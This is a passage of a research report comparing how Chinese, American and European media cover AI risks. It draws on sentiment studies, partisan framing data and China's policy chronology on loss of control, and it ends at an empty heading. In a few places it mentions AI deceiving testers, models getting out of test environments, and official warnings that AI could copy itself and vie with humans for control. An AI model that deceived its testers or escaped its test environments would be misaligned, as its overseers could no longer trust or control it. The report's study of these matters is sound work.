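An article with 12 positive words and 3 negative ones scores 3. This method can misread official Chinese. Party leaders often call for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and an article built around that phrase could score as positive even though it responds to a danger. Still, word counts alone are unlikely to explain the result, since the topics also support it.

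Newer work suggests that official coverage changed after the release of ChatGPT. *Changes in Government Attention to AI Topics* (Zhu and Zhong, 2024) examines about 16,343 articles from People's Daily Online. The articles mainly promoted AI and its uses from March 2021 to November 2022, then gradually turned towards criticism and reflection on potential risks from December 2022 to February 2024. This evidence is useful but needs checking. Zhu and Zhong, who work at a police college, treat the website as a record of the government's attention to AI, and they conclude that the government's attitude is rational and balanced. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so some of the new criticism may have been about a foreign product rather than Chinese companies' AI.

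Studies of what Chinese internet users write provide a rough check on whether the news matches its readers' worries. *Risk Characteristics and Semantic Imagery of Generative AI* (Kuang and Liu, 2024) analyzed discussions on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Users saw AI as a fairly low risk that people take on voluntarily, although they felt uncertain about it. The dangers they named were mostly threats to national security and to their own income. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) compared institutions with ordinary users in 20,037 posts on the microblogging site Weibo from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions stressed compliance with the rules, while ordinary users often turned to satire. People often use satire to get around censorship, and software that counts positive words will often miss it.

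### What investigative journalists expose

The 23 WeChat investigations that Sixth Tone described come from *Scrutinizing Algorithms*, a study by Ji, Kuai and Zamith (2024). They searched WeChat for the Chinese words for "AI" and "algorithm", which returned more than 45,000 results. They found 11 investigations in the first 30 pages and 12 more through the accounts that had published those 11. The search results were ranked partly by popularity, so the sample shows which critical articles readers were likely to come across, but not how much of Chinese AI journalism is critical. The study is compatible with the positive coverage that Zeng and colleagues found, because a few widely read investigations can appear among thousands of promotional articles. The two studies also cover different years, since the investigations all appeared after 2018.

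Going by the titles, at least nine of the 23 investigations are about work. They cover delivery riders, people in small towns who label data to train AI, and programmers who fear for their jobs. Another four are about dating or falling in love with machines. No title suggests a story about AI and weapons, or about a system that escapes its operators' control. But the sample ends in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared, and a sample from 2026 might look different.

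Most of the reporters had a background in social or business journalism and used traditional reporting methods. Lai Youxuan, who investigated delivery riders for the magazine *People*, began by approaching riders resting at the roadside. Many suspected her of working for the platforms, so she looked for riders online instead. Most of the engineers she contacted at the two big delivery companies refused to talk, citing confidentiality, so she had to reconstruct the system from public documents and academic research.

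Only one of the 23 articles tested an algorithm. Reporters for *Half Moon Talk* ordered taxis at the same time and place on different phones. In 5 of 12 tests, the estimated price was higher on an iPhone than on an Android phone, often by no more than half a yuan. Twelve tests are too few to rule out chance. The outlet is more interesting than the result, because Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes *Half Moon Talk*, although Ji and colleagues describe their sample as free of state media. The article shows that party media also criticize private companies. It quoted an official from Shanghai's consumer protection committee who accused the platforms of abusing their algorithms.

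Ji and colleagues found that the journalists acted as watchdogs towards companies and as loyal helpers towards the state. One investigation, published after the government's March 2022 rules had taken effect, described recommendation algorithms as addictive, presented the rules as a solution, and noted that apps had added buttons to turn off personalized content. Readers of the sampled articles could learn how an algorithm times a delivery rider, but would find hardly anything about how public bodies such as courts or the police might use AI. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council tells the media to "publicize the new progress and effectiveness of AI". That instruction leaves room to criticize a company's misconduct but not the national plan.

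Sixth Tone credits media pressure with helping to curb facial recognition at hotel check-ins, but notes that media investigations are more likely to change things when they match what regulators already want. This makes it hard to separate the influence of the press from that of the regulators.

Censorship only partly explains what is missing. Sixth Tone's *For Chinese Journalists, An Uphill Battle to Scrutinize AI* blames small budgets, a shortage of technical staff and companies that keep reporters away from their engineers. These obstacles would matter even more for a story about loss of control. A reporter can find an exhausted delivery rider on the street, but learning that a model deceived its testers requires access to a laboratory or a source inside one.

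### How loss of control entered official language

Chinese scientists and policy advisers wrote about loss of control well before the top leaders mentioned it in public. The following chronology draws on Sheehan, on Sheehan and Singer, on DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, and on Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

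| Date | Who | What they wrote or said |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Wen Gao, a leading computer scientist, and coauthors | Without countermeasures, AI that improves itself will lead to catastrophe |
| September 2021 | Expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology | AI should always be under human control |
| October 2023 | Xi Jinping, in the Global AI Governance Initiative | AI should always remain under human control |
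| July 2024 | The Party leadership, at its Third Plenum | China should set up oversight of AI *anquan* |
| September 2025 | TC260, in Framework 2.0 | Developers should build in means to stop AI in extreme situations |
| July 2026 | Xi, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai | First known public use of "loss of control" (*shikong*) specifically about AI |
| September 2026 | TC260, in Framework 3.0 | AI may show a self-accelerating trend |

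Gao's paper mattered because Gao has led a study session on AI for the Politburo. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of human extinction. Sheehan argues that academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate. That makes it more plausible that the scientists' worries affected the official documents, though similar wording doesn't prove it.

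Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. One is that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and TC260 suggests keeping sensitive material out of training data to counter this. For loss of control, it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control", and wants humans to make the final decision at critical stages. TC260 also warns that criminals could use open-weight models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers, to train malicious ones. But Sheehan and Singer found no advice on open-weight models beyond a call to strengthen the assessment of inherited flaws.

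### How much of this reached the news

Chinese news media carried some of these warnings. In the weeks after the Third Plenum, the Party published an official explainer that linked AI with risks to employment, privacy and international relations but didn't mention extreme risks. *People's Daily* then ran an op-ed that went further, stressing the dangers of large models and calling for research into "frontier safety technology". The newspaper's readers could thus have come across the subject by mid-2024, though only as a topic for research.

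*China Daily* was much more vivid. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), published on 13 November 2025, two months after TC260 released Framework 2.0, told foreign readers that AI might one day copy itself, become self-aware and start "vying with humanity for control". Jiang presented this as a striking part of the new framework, but TC260 had included a very similar warning in the first version a year earlier. The article names no company and no accident. Both of its experts praise the framework, and the last part is headed "China solution". The article covers risks that foreign readers would recognize but says very little about censorship or political content, which Sheehan and Singer call the Party's unwavering focus.

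Some of the warnings in Chinese media come from abroad. On 10 September 2026, the website of the party newspaper *Guangming Daily* carried a *Global Times* report that researchers at Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report credited the American news site Axios. Cowhig (2026) translated its headline as "U.S. Researcher Issues 'Doomsday Warning'" in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. So Chinese readers learned about the risk of extinction as something Americans had said about AI in general, not as a finding about any Chinese model.

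There seems to be no count of how often Chinese-language news mentions loss of control. The examples show that Chinese media sometimes mention it, but not whether this is common. News reports can also leave out most of a strong warning in an official document. Xinhua's three paragraphs on Framework 3.0, for example, refer only to "new challenges".

### Concern, control or diplomacy?

The best evidence that cautious official coverage reflects real concern is how China released Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published it during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later. Chinese diplomats used the UN meetings to promote a vague plan for spreading AI instead. The first version of the framework had led to a draft list of technical standards within four months, which would be unlikely for a document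 meant only for show. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity scholar in Beijing, wrote in a Chinese-language commentary that the attention to existential risks was among the new version's most important changes.

There is also evidence for less flattering explanations. TC260 issued both versions with an official English translation and said that the first was meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. In DigiChina's collection, the analyst Xiaomeng Lu argues that Chinese officials saw extreme risks as distant while Chinese models lagged, but that now the models are approaching the frontier, leaders have more reason to show foreign governments and customers that they share their concerns. In June, People's Daily Online (2026) combined an appeal for cooperation with complaints about American "smears", which fits this reading. Rebecca Arcesati, another contributor, warns that "controllability"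 can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

Political control and real concern are hard to separate, because a party that insists on controlling everything important has its own reason to fear a machine that nobody controls. Sheehan and Singer make this point in passing when they list the fear that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". A Straits Times columnist argues in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart, a worry that the Minister of State Security set out in September 2026. That ranking is probably right, but it doesn't mean that the fear of losing control of AI is fake.

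There is good evidence that Chinese scientists and standards experts are really concerned about AI's dangers, and weaker evidence that the top leadership is. Even the experts differ in their views. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the Shanghai conference, concludes that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win support, and that joint work against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons may have a better chance. Sheehan surveyed about a dozen Chinese policy experts and found that the threat to jobs rose from sixth of seven risks in 2024 to second in 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else, including catastrophic risk. He calls the surveys "very unscientific", but they are one of the few direct measures of what these experts worry about.

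News coverage alone cannot show whether Chinese officials believe the warnings about AI, because editors in party media print what officials want printed. It could still help rule out some explanations. If the warnings are mostly diplomacy, they should be stronger in *China Daily* than in the domestic *People's Daily*, and should cluster around summits. Jiang's article is vivid enough to make this worth testing, by comparing the two papers' reports on the same documents over several years.

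That comparison would not separate concern about runaway AI from a desire for political control, since both are aimed at people inside China. The remedies officials propose would be a better way to tell them apart. Officials who mainly want political control will ask for content filters, user registration and licenses. Those who fear loss of control will also want tests for deception and self-copying, and ways to shut a system down. So far, China's binding rules have mostly covered filters, registration and licenses, while remedies for loss of control remain in voluntary guidance.

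Chinese warnings about AI would be even more convincing if they led the government to hold back its own companies. Kendra Schaefer, a policy analyst who also contributed to DigiChina's collection, expects China to step up testing before release and to tighten the rules on what its AI companies can publish. If the regulator delayed a leading Chinese model because it had failed a test for loss of control, and *People's Daily* reported the reason, the warnings would be hard to explain as diplomacy.

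## How do American and European media write about the dangers of AI?

American and European media mostly warn about AI harms that are already happening or seem close, such as disinformation, lost jobs and invasions of privacy. Warnings of human extinction appeared in only about 7 percent of the articles that mentioned any harm, according to the best available count, though critics of the press often complain about them. American outlets on the left and right mean quite different things by the misuse of AI. Nearly all of this evidence is from 2024 or earlier.

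### Before and after ChatGPT

American newspapers used to treat AI mainly as a business story. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, coded 399 articles that five newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. Benefits came up in 52.9 percent of the articles and risks in 47.6 percent. The gap was small even though 64.7 percent of the articles cited someone from a company. Journalists described common risks, such as job losses and privacy, more concretely than any of the benefits, but were vague about threats to human existence.

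Coverage began to change before ChatGPT. Ethics came up in 8.1 percent of the articles from 2017 and 26.8 percent of those from 2018, and negative articles became more common. But the trend may not have lasted, or may not have reached Europe. Zai and colleagues studied a sample of American and European coverage that ends two weeks before ChatGPT's release. They found that progress made up 35.5 percent of all frames and that ethics was the least common of the six frames they tracked.

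The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 greatly increased news coverage of AI and, to a lesser extent, made its tone more negative. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) examines 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. The number of headlines rose from 273 in the six months before the release to 1,409 in the six months after. Negative sentiment rose by 58.84 percent from its earlier level and positive sentiment fell by 26.46 percent, though positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

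Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine features of a headline. The score goes up if AI is the subject of the sentence, if the verb is one normally used for people, or if the headline mentions an uprising of machines. The index rose by 61.41 percent in the five regional newspapers but fell by 6.82 percent in the five national ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms that had hardly covered AI before were less prepared to write about it soberly. This is plausible, but some of the regional papers had published very few headlines about AI before ChatGPT, so their percentages are unreliable.

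Sanguinetti and Palomo also base their index on the debatable assumption that portraying AI as autonomous and opaque is a misconception, so a headline such as "Chatbot deceives its testers" would score as anxious even if it were true. That assumption was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases of models going beyond their test environments.

### Left and right in the United States

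The most detailed evidence on partisan differences comes from a study by Allaham and colleagues, which covers six countries, including the United States and Britain. They collected free-to-read articles in English from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o picked out 12,385 articles that described at least one negative impact of AI and sorted the impacts into seven categories of risk. On 300 impacts the team had also coded by hand, the model scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Nearly 8,000 of the articles came from 69 outlets that the team counted as American. They used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check for the outlets' political leanings.

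| Risk | All US articles | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The other three categories were failures and limitations of AI systems (20.1 percent of all American articles), privacy and security (14.4 percent), and human-computer interaction, which includes relying on AI too much (9.2 percent). An article can fall into several categories, so the shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

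Right-wing outlets focused on the misuse of AI, while left-wing outlets wrote about misuse and about socioeconomic and environmental harm almost equally often. Allaham and colleagues' summary of the contrast, misuse on the right and socioeconomic and environmental harm on the left, therefore fits only the right-wing outlets well. Outlets slightly right of center, such as *Forbes* and *Fortune*, had the highest share of socioeconomic stories, at 40.2 percent. Interest in AI's economic effects therefore seems more closely associated with business journalism than with left-wing politics.

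Right-wing and left-wing outlets also disagreed about who was misusing AI. Right-wing outlets warned that the government could use it to "push a leftist agenda", and complained that chatbots preferred left-leaning newspapers. Left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. They differed on discrimination too. Right-wing outlets objected when Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of color, while left-wing outlets covered the wrongful arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition tool flagged her as a suspected carjacker.

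These are examples rather than counts, but they matter for coordination because some of the American worry about misuse is about other Americans, and a treaty with China would not relieve that worry. No government wants terrorists to get help with weapons, which makes misuse look like a good subject for an international agreement, but Allaham and colleagues found very few articles in left-wing outlets about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

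The samples of partisan outlets are also a poor guide to what most conservatives and liberals in the United States read or watch, though the figures describe the sampled websites reasonably well. The right-wing group has only about 460 articles, more than half of them from two websites, Hot Air and NewsBusters. NewsBusters exists to expose liberal bias in the media, so its reporting on liberal bias in chatbots is unsurprising. Fox News is not among the five largest sources on the right. More than a third of the left-wing articles come from Mashable, which mostly covers technology and entertainment.

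The results also depend on how risks are categorized. The same team's larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covers English-language outlets in 27 countries and uses different categories. In that study, right-wing outlets in North America had the highest share of articles on "societal" risks, at 58.8 percent. This seems to contradict the six-country study, probably because "societal" covers political manipulation as well as job losses, so it includes complaints that the six-country study counted as misuse.

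It is hard to tell from the six-country figures how much coverage is about loss of control, because the category for AI failures includes everything from a chatbot's mistakes to a system that pursues its own goals. Left-wing outlets tended to write about what the systems could not do, for example ChatGPT's "crude guardrails", while right-wing outlets tended to write about extinction and the loss of control over civilization. The 27-country study has a separate category for existential risks, which include extinction, loss of control and AI acting against human interests. These risks appeared in 9.1 percent of articles in right-wing outlets and 6.8 percent in left-wing ones. The gap is small, but it suggests that existential risk is not a left-wing cause in the media.

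### Europe, country by country

News coverage offers only limited evidence for Europeans' reputation for worrying about AI more than Americans do and caring more about rights. *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Duberry and Hamidi, 2021) found American coverage more optimistic than pessimistic and European coverage more balanced. But the study covered just 35 articles from five outlets over 30 days, and the *New York Times* was the only American outlet. Europe was then at the peak of the crisis, while the United States had not yet been hit hard, and Duberry and Hamidi argue that the framing of AI followed the course of the pandemic.

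The 27-country study has far more articles, and it shows only small differences:

| Risk | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 52.2% | 50.9% |
| Legal and rights-related | 34.3% | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance on AI) | 16.0% | 14.1% |
| Content safety (such as abusive material) | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| Existential | 9.0% | 6.7% |

The gap on rights is just 1.4 points. Left-wing outlets in Europe stressed rights in 52.1 percent of their articles, but they supplied only 2.5 percent of the European sample. The study includes only outlets that publish in English, so the European sample probably comes from Britain more than anywhere else.

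Misuse was the most common risk in British articles, at 38.0 percent, compared with 31.1 percent in the United States. The *Guardian* supplied 38 percent of the British articles, so its choice of topics strongly affects that result. Allaham and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with different findings on partisanship. In 2018, researchers found that right-leaning British outlets highlighted economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones highlighted discrimination and privacy. A 2023 study of British headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong polarization.

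**France, Spain, Portugal and Belgium.** González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*, read 290 texts that mentioned AI in one newspaper from each country in January 2024. They found 271 statements about risks, and the four newspapers had quite different priorities:

| Share of each paper's risk statements | *Le Figaro* (France) | *El País* (Spain) | *Público* (Portugal) | *Le Soir* (Belgium) |
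|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of public opinion | 42% | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| Use of content without permission | 10% | 11% | 24% | 10% |
| General disorder and uncertainty | 2% | 22% or 25% | 12% | 8% |
| Loss of privacy and security | 10% | 4% | 12% | 10% |

(The study gives both figures for disorder in *El País*.)

González-Arias and López-García conclude that national context strongly influences how the press presents AI risks. That may be true, but a sample of one newspaper per country is too small to establish it. *Le Figaro* is conservative and the other three lean left or progressive, so the differences could just as well come from politics. An average of 68 statements per newspaper is also very few to divide among fourteen categories. The month sampled, January 2024, was unusual too. The *New York Times* had just sued OpenAI over the use of its articles, and the World Economic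 Forum had named disinformation as one of the most serious global risks, in a year when billions of people were due to vote. A sample from another month might have produced a different ranking.

The newspapers' sources also differed. *Le Soir* relied most on researchers and experts, who made 38 percent of its risk statements, while politicians made none. In *Le Figaro*, politicians made 17 percent and technology company representatives made 11 percent.

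**Spain and the AI Act.** The closest study of how the media cover regulation is *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026). It counts the passages on each theme in four Spanish newspapers' coverage of the European Union's main AI law between January 2020 and August 2024. Risks came first with 488 passages, and human rights and European values were close behind with 450. Data and privacy had 277, bias had 199 and jobs had 135, while existential and philosophical risks had only 32. Risks and rights ranked high partly because the law sorts AI systems by risk and aims to protect fundamental rights, so reporters who followed it closely would naturally write about both.

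Spanish journalists gave somewhat more space to corporate lobbying (79 passages) than to digital rights groups (62), and seldom discussed the two together. *El Diario* often quoted activists who wanted a stricter law, while *El Español* named no digital rights groups. Readers of the two papers would have got different ideas of who was fighting over the law.

Only 40 passages are about "digital sovereignty", the EU's term for controlling its own digital systems and data, but this count probably understates how much the media cover dependence on foreign technology. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez suspect that the idea is too vague for journalists to explain easily, and articles can cover dependence without using the term. *El Diario* and *El Mundo* reported that OpenAI might withdraw from Europe, and *El Mundo* also reported that Meta was not launching new models there. Readers learn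 from these stories that American companies decide which AI Europeans can use.

The largest gap in the evidence is on Germany. Zai and colleagues included German newspapers but did not report results by country. The headline study provides only limited evidence. Its anxiety index fell by 19.66 percent in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* after ChatGPT's release and rose by 19.48 percent in the regional *Münchner Merkur*.

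Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, found that European regulation was more prominent in Spanish-language news than in English-language news, and that stories about competition between the United States and China appeared only in English. Seven of their nine Spanish-language outlets are Latin American, so the result shows that European rules make news in Latin America but provides little evidence about Europe's own press.

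### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI. Sanguinetti and Palomo quote the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that people who warn of an AI apocalypse are "dissuading the public from scrutinizing the actual harms" of their own work. Paganoni and Becerra found that technology leaders often shape the extinction story in the news. In March 2023, the signers of an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Paganoni and Becerra think the letter arguably reflects a push for self-regulation by the industry, but that reading is strained, because the signers also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one quickly.

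Extinction stories seem too rare to be crowding out other stories. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* has the best count. Of 16,312 articles that described a negative impact of AI, 7.2 percent mentioned an existential risk, 32.9 percent a legal or rights-related risk and 50.6 percent a societal one. The articles that mentioned existential risk made up just under 3 percent of all 42,853 articles about AI in the initial sample. The classification was fairly rough, with a score of 0.60 across all categories, and GPT-4o put about one impact in seven in a plainly wrong category. The gap between Europe and North America is therefore uncertain, but errors of this size are very unlikely to hide a heavy focus on extinction.

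The regional figures don't show a clear trade-off either. European outlets wrote more than North American ones about both existential risk and every present harm in the table above. Africa and the Middle East fit the critics' view better. African outlets had the lowest share of existential risk and the highest share of societal risks. Middle Eastern outlets were about level with European ones on existential risk and had the lowest share of societal risks. With so few regions, this pattern could easily be chance.

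Entman's objection that counting ignores prominence is fair, since one front-page interview with a famous scientist may influence the debate more than fifty short reports about biased software. Critics can also reasonably point out that politicians have limited time, even if newspapers have room for both subjects. Both objections are about the effects of coverage rather than its amount, so counting articles cannot settle them.

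People who take catastrophic risk seriously can object that the same 7 percent is far too low. Newspapers are built to report events. A wrongful arrest has a victim, a date and perhaps a lawsuit, whereas a catastrophe that hasn't happened is news only when somebody important talks about it. This would explain why existential risk gets little space, why stories about it so often feature technology leaders, and why Chuan and colleagues found those stories vague. The amount of coverage would then be a poor guide to the size of the danger, as it was in 2019, when newspapers wrote little about pandemics.

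The right amount of coverage depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, which the two camps disagree about. A 7 percent share of articles about harms will seem absurdly low to someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in ten, and too high to someone who considers that science fiction. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa and González-Arias describe people who go further, playing down the risks of AI and trying to discredit those who warn about them.

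No one seems to have published a count of how often American or European news mentioned existential risk in 2025 or 2026. The share of stories that mention it has probably grown since 2024, because reporters can now cover models getting out of their test environments, and the subject used to lack events like that. The stories have probably also become more specific, with a named company, a date and a damaged system.

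A new count of articles could test the critics' claim of crowding out better than the old counts did. An article can mention several risks, so the share of articles on jobs, bias and privacy doesn't have to fall when the share on loss of control rises. If it did fall in the months after the 2026 incidents, and fell most in the outlets that covered them heavily, that would be the first good evidence for the critics' claim.

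## How does each country's press portray the other country's AI?

American newspapers mostly portray Chinese technology as a competitor or a threat. Chinese state media mostly portray American AI policy as an attempt to hold other countries back. Researchers have studied American coverage much more closely, coding thousands of articles about Chinese technology. The evidence on Chinese coverage of American AI consists mostly of individual commentaries, many of them in English.

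Chinese state media and some Chinese scholars say American coverage is biased. The studies behind this charge find plenty of suspicion and very little praise, but they don't test whether American papers treat China worse than they would treat any other rival.

### A Washington paper and a Hong Kong paper

*A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compares how the *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post* covered the competition between China and the United States for leadership in AI. To handle 3,055 texts, Nguyen and Hekman combined hand coding with a dictionary method, in which researchers list words that signal a frame, such as "surveillance" for a privacy frame, and software searches for them. The software also recognized names, such as those of countries and companies, which helps connect a frame with China or the United States.

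The *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post* had similar views of what AI could do, but portrayed risks and conflicts differently. The *Washington Post* seemed more critical of AI, while the *South China Morning Post* presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence. Piper and Pearman later found much the same contrast using a dictionary instead of a topic model, which makes the finding more believable. But neither method can reliably distinguish an article that makes a claim from one that rejects it. For example, an article that rejects American claims about Chinese surveillance also contains the word "surveillance".

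The Hong Kong paper doesn't represent mainland party media, because it works outside the mainland's system of press instructions. Its article *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reports on a *People's Daily* commentary, and its headline describes *People's Daily* in a way no party newspaper would. The paper may emphasize growth as much because of its business readers or its owner, Alibaba, as because of Beijing.

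### Is American coverage of Chinese technology biased?

Xie and Jiang (2025), in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, coded 2,106 articles about Chinese digital technology, including AI, 5G and cloud computing. They assigned each article one of four frames and a tone:

| | *New York Times* | *Wall Street Journal* |
|---|---|---|
| Competition frame | 38.9% | 56.6% |
| Threat frame | 27.3% | 23.1% |
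| Confrontation frame | 26.9% | 17.0% |
| Cooperation frame | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| Negative tone | 27.4% | 13.0% |
| Neutral tone | 66.3% | 83.0% |
| Positive tone | 6.3% | 4.0% |

Cooperation is rare in both papers, and negative articles outnumber positive ones by about four to one. But three quarters of the articles are neutral, which weakens the charge of bias. Xie and Jiang respond that neutral articles often contain implicit bias, which may be true but makes the charge hard to disprove.

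The choice of frames also affects the result. Three of the four involve rivalry or danger, and none covers ordinary business or scientific news, so an article about a popular new Chinese app would probably be classified under competition.

Xie and Jiang say their sample covers 2016 to 2023, but their yearly figures stop at 2020 and already add up to all 2,106 articles, so the sample seems to end two years before ChatGPT's release. The share of *New York Times* articles that were negative rose from 19.7 percent in 2016 to 30.8 percent in 2017, then fell to 22.3 percent in 2020, so the yearly figures don't show a steady turn against China. The number of negative articles still grew from 14 in 2016 to 99 in 2019, because the newspaper published far more on the subject.

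Some of the threatening coverage was about threatening events, which newspapers can exaggerate but can hardly ignore. Xie and Jiang's examples include a report on the American indictment of four Chinese military officers for hacking the credit agency Equifax, a breach that exposed the data of nearly 145 million people.

In *Frame Analysis of Chinese Science and Technology Coverage in Mainstream American Newspapers*, Yang and Zhang (2026) conclude more firmly that bias is widespread. They read 356 articles that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between 2008 and 2024. The articles covered nine fields with celebrated Chinese achievements, including clean energy, high-speed rail, space and quantum technology, but not AI.

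The study's main criticism is that American papers write about the politics and economics of Chinese science rather than the science. According to its summary, scientific frames make up only 19.85 percent of all frames. But the summary counts 77 articles with a scientific frame, while the tables for the separate fields add up to 137, which would raise the share to about 28 percent. The criticism is much more accurate for coverage of solar panels and trains than for six other fields, including space, quantum technology and vaccines, where 102 of 135 articles had a scientific frame.

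Yang and Zhang also found that 26 of the 29 articles about the social effects of high-speed rail stressed harm. Many of these covered the July 2011 crash and how officials handled it. Showing bias would require comparing them with American reports on a similar crash in another country. That comparison is more necessary because Piper and Pearman found that North American papers are relatively negative whatever the subject. Some articles even praised the Chinese government's support for clean energy as an example for Washington, which Yang and Zhang interpret as using China to suit American political needs.

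Where these researchers work matters, but not enough to dismiss them. Xie and Jiang are at two institutions in Shanghai, and they sometimes write like officials, as when they describe the first Trump administration as continuing to "malign and suppress China". Yang and Zhang are at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state university in Beijing. But Chinese academics don't have to make this accusation, since Yang and Zhang cite Chinese scholars who consider foreign science reporting fairly balanced. McInerney (2024) makes a related charge from outside China, arguing in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that American coverage of an AI arms race draws on anti-Chinese racism.

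### Does the word "China" make AI news more negative?

*News Media Sentiment Toward Chinese AI* compares articles about China and AI with articles about AI in general, a comparison the two Chinese studies lack. It covers news from twelve countries between May 2023 and May 2024. Microsoft's software rated roughly 60 to 75 percent of the articles negative, with no substantial difference between the two groups. This counts against the idea that the press was especially hostile to Chinese AI, at least before DeepSeek became famous.

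This is fairly weak evidence, however. The software could well rate an article about China and AI as negative because it attacks American export controls on chips. The negative share is also about twice what Piper and Pearman found in North American papers, so the software may be rating many sober articles as negative.

The study found no significant link between a country's coverage and either its public opinion of China or its participation in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of investment abroad. With only twelve countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

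### DeepSeek as a national story

DeepSeek reportedly built its January 2025 model with a fraction of the money and hardware behind OpenAI's. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the release "AI's Sputnik moment". The *Columbia Journalism Review* observed that much of the American coverage presented the event through a "geopolitical lens". It interviewed Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site *Rest of World*. Zhou described a common stereotype in mainstream coverage that every Chinese business, and even every individual, acts to compete with America. She had read posts on X by DeepSeek's researchers, who seemed to regard their work more as a scientific breakthrough that they wanted their peers to see.

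The low cost was newsworthy but easy to exaggerate. Zhou pointed out that DeepSeek had stockpiled Nvidia chips early on and drawn on earlier research from Silicon Valley. The release showed that a Chinese company could do more with fewer chips, but it did not show that chips had stopped mattering or that China had overtaken the United States.

Practical obstacles help explain why the geopolitical version is so common. Foreign reporters struggle to get visas, and Chinese citizens usually can't work as correspondents for foreign media in China. Chinese founders avoid attention, partly because they expect foreign journalists to turn whatever they say into a story about US-China rivalry. Reporters who can't reach the engineers presumably rely more on American officials and investors, who have their own reasons to talk about rivalry.

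Chinese party media also turned DeepSeek into a national symbol. In *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other*, Lupano (2025) compared 27 commentaries on the Chinese website of *People's Daily* with 15 articles in its Italian edition. The Chinese commentaries played down individuals and presented innovation as progress led by the Party. The Italian articles were more assertive and put more weight on China's ability to compete. This is one of the few direct comparisons of what party media tell Chinese and foreign readers. It suggests that people who read only the foreign editions can overestimate how combative the domestic coverage is. But the samples are small, and some of the difference may come from comparing commentaries with other kinds of article.

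### Copied models and censored answers

Later coverage of Chinese AI has focused on two accusations. One is that Chinese companies copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely use this technique, often on their own models, so the dispute is about permission. The *Global Times* article *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026) quotes the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which defines "adversarial distillation" as extracting a model's abilities "at scale through unauthorized access".

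Outsiders can rarely check whether a particular Chinese company has distilled an American model, that is, used its answers to train another model, because the American companies hold the records of who used their models. Articles that use words such as "theft" or "smear" assume an answer before anyone has seen the evidence. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) makes the same accusation against the United States in its headline, with the words "blame China but distill its models". The two cases differ because companies that release open-weight models usually allow others to build on them, whereas OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its answers to develop a competing model.

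The second accusation, censorship, has a much firmer basis, since Chinese chatbots do avoid certain subjects. TC260's 2024 standard requires censorship, and HRIC (2026), a human rights group, noted in July that Chinese models still reflected political restrictions.

Some commentators see a hidden purpose behind this fact. Raleigh (2026), in *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, warns of dependency, censorship and Chinese leverage over the West. Dependency is a reasonable concern, because a company that builds its products on a foreign model may find it hard to switch. But censored answers don't prove the deliberate deception that "Trojan horse" implies. Zhou argues instead that competition at home is so fierce that Chinese technology companies have to look for customers abroad. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not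 Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), they have found ways to compete there despite the restrictions.

### How Chinese media portray American AI

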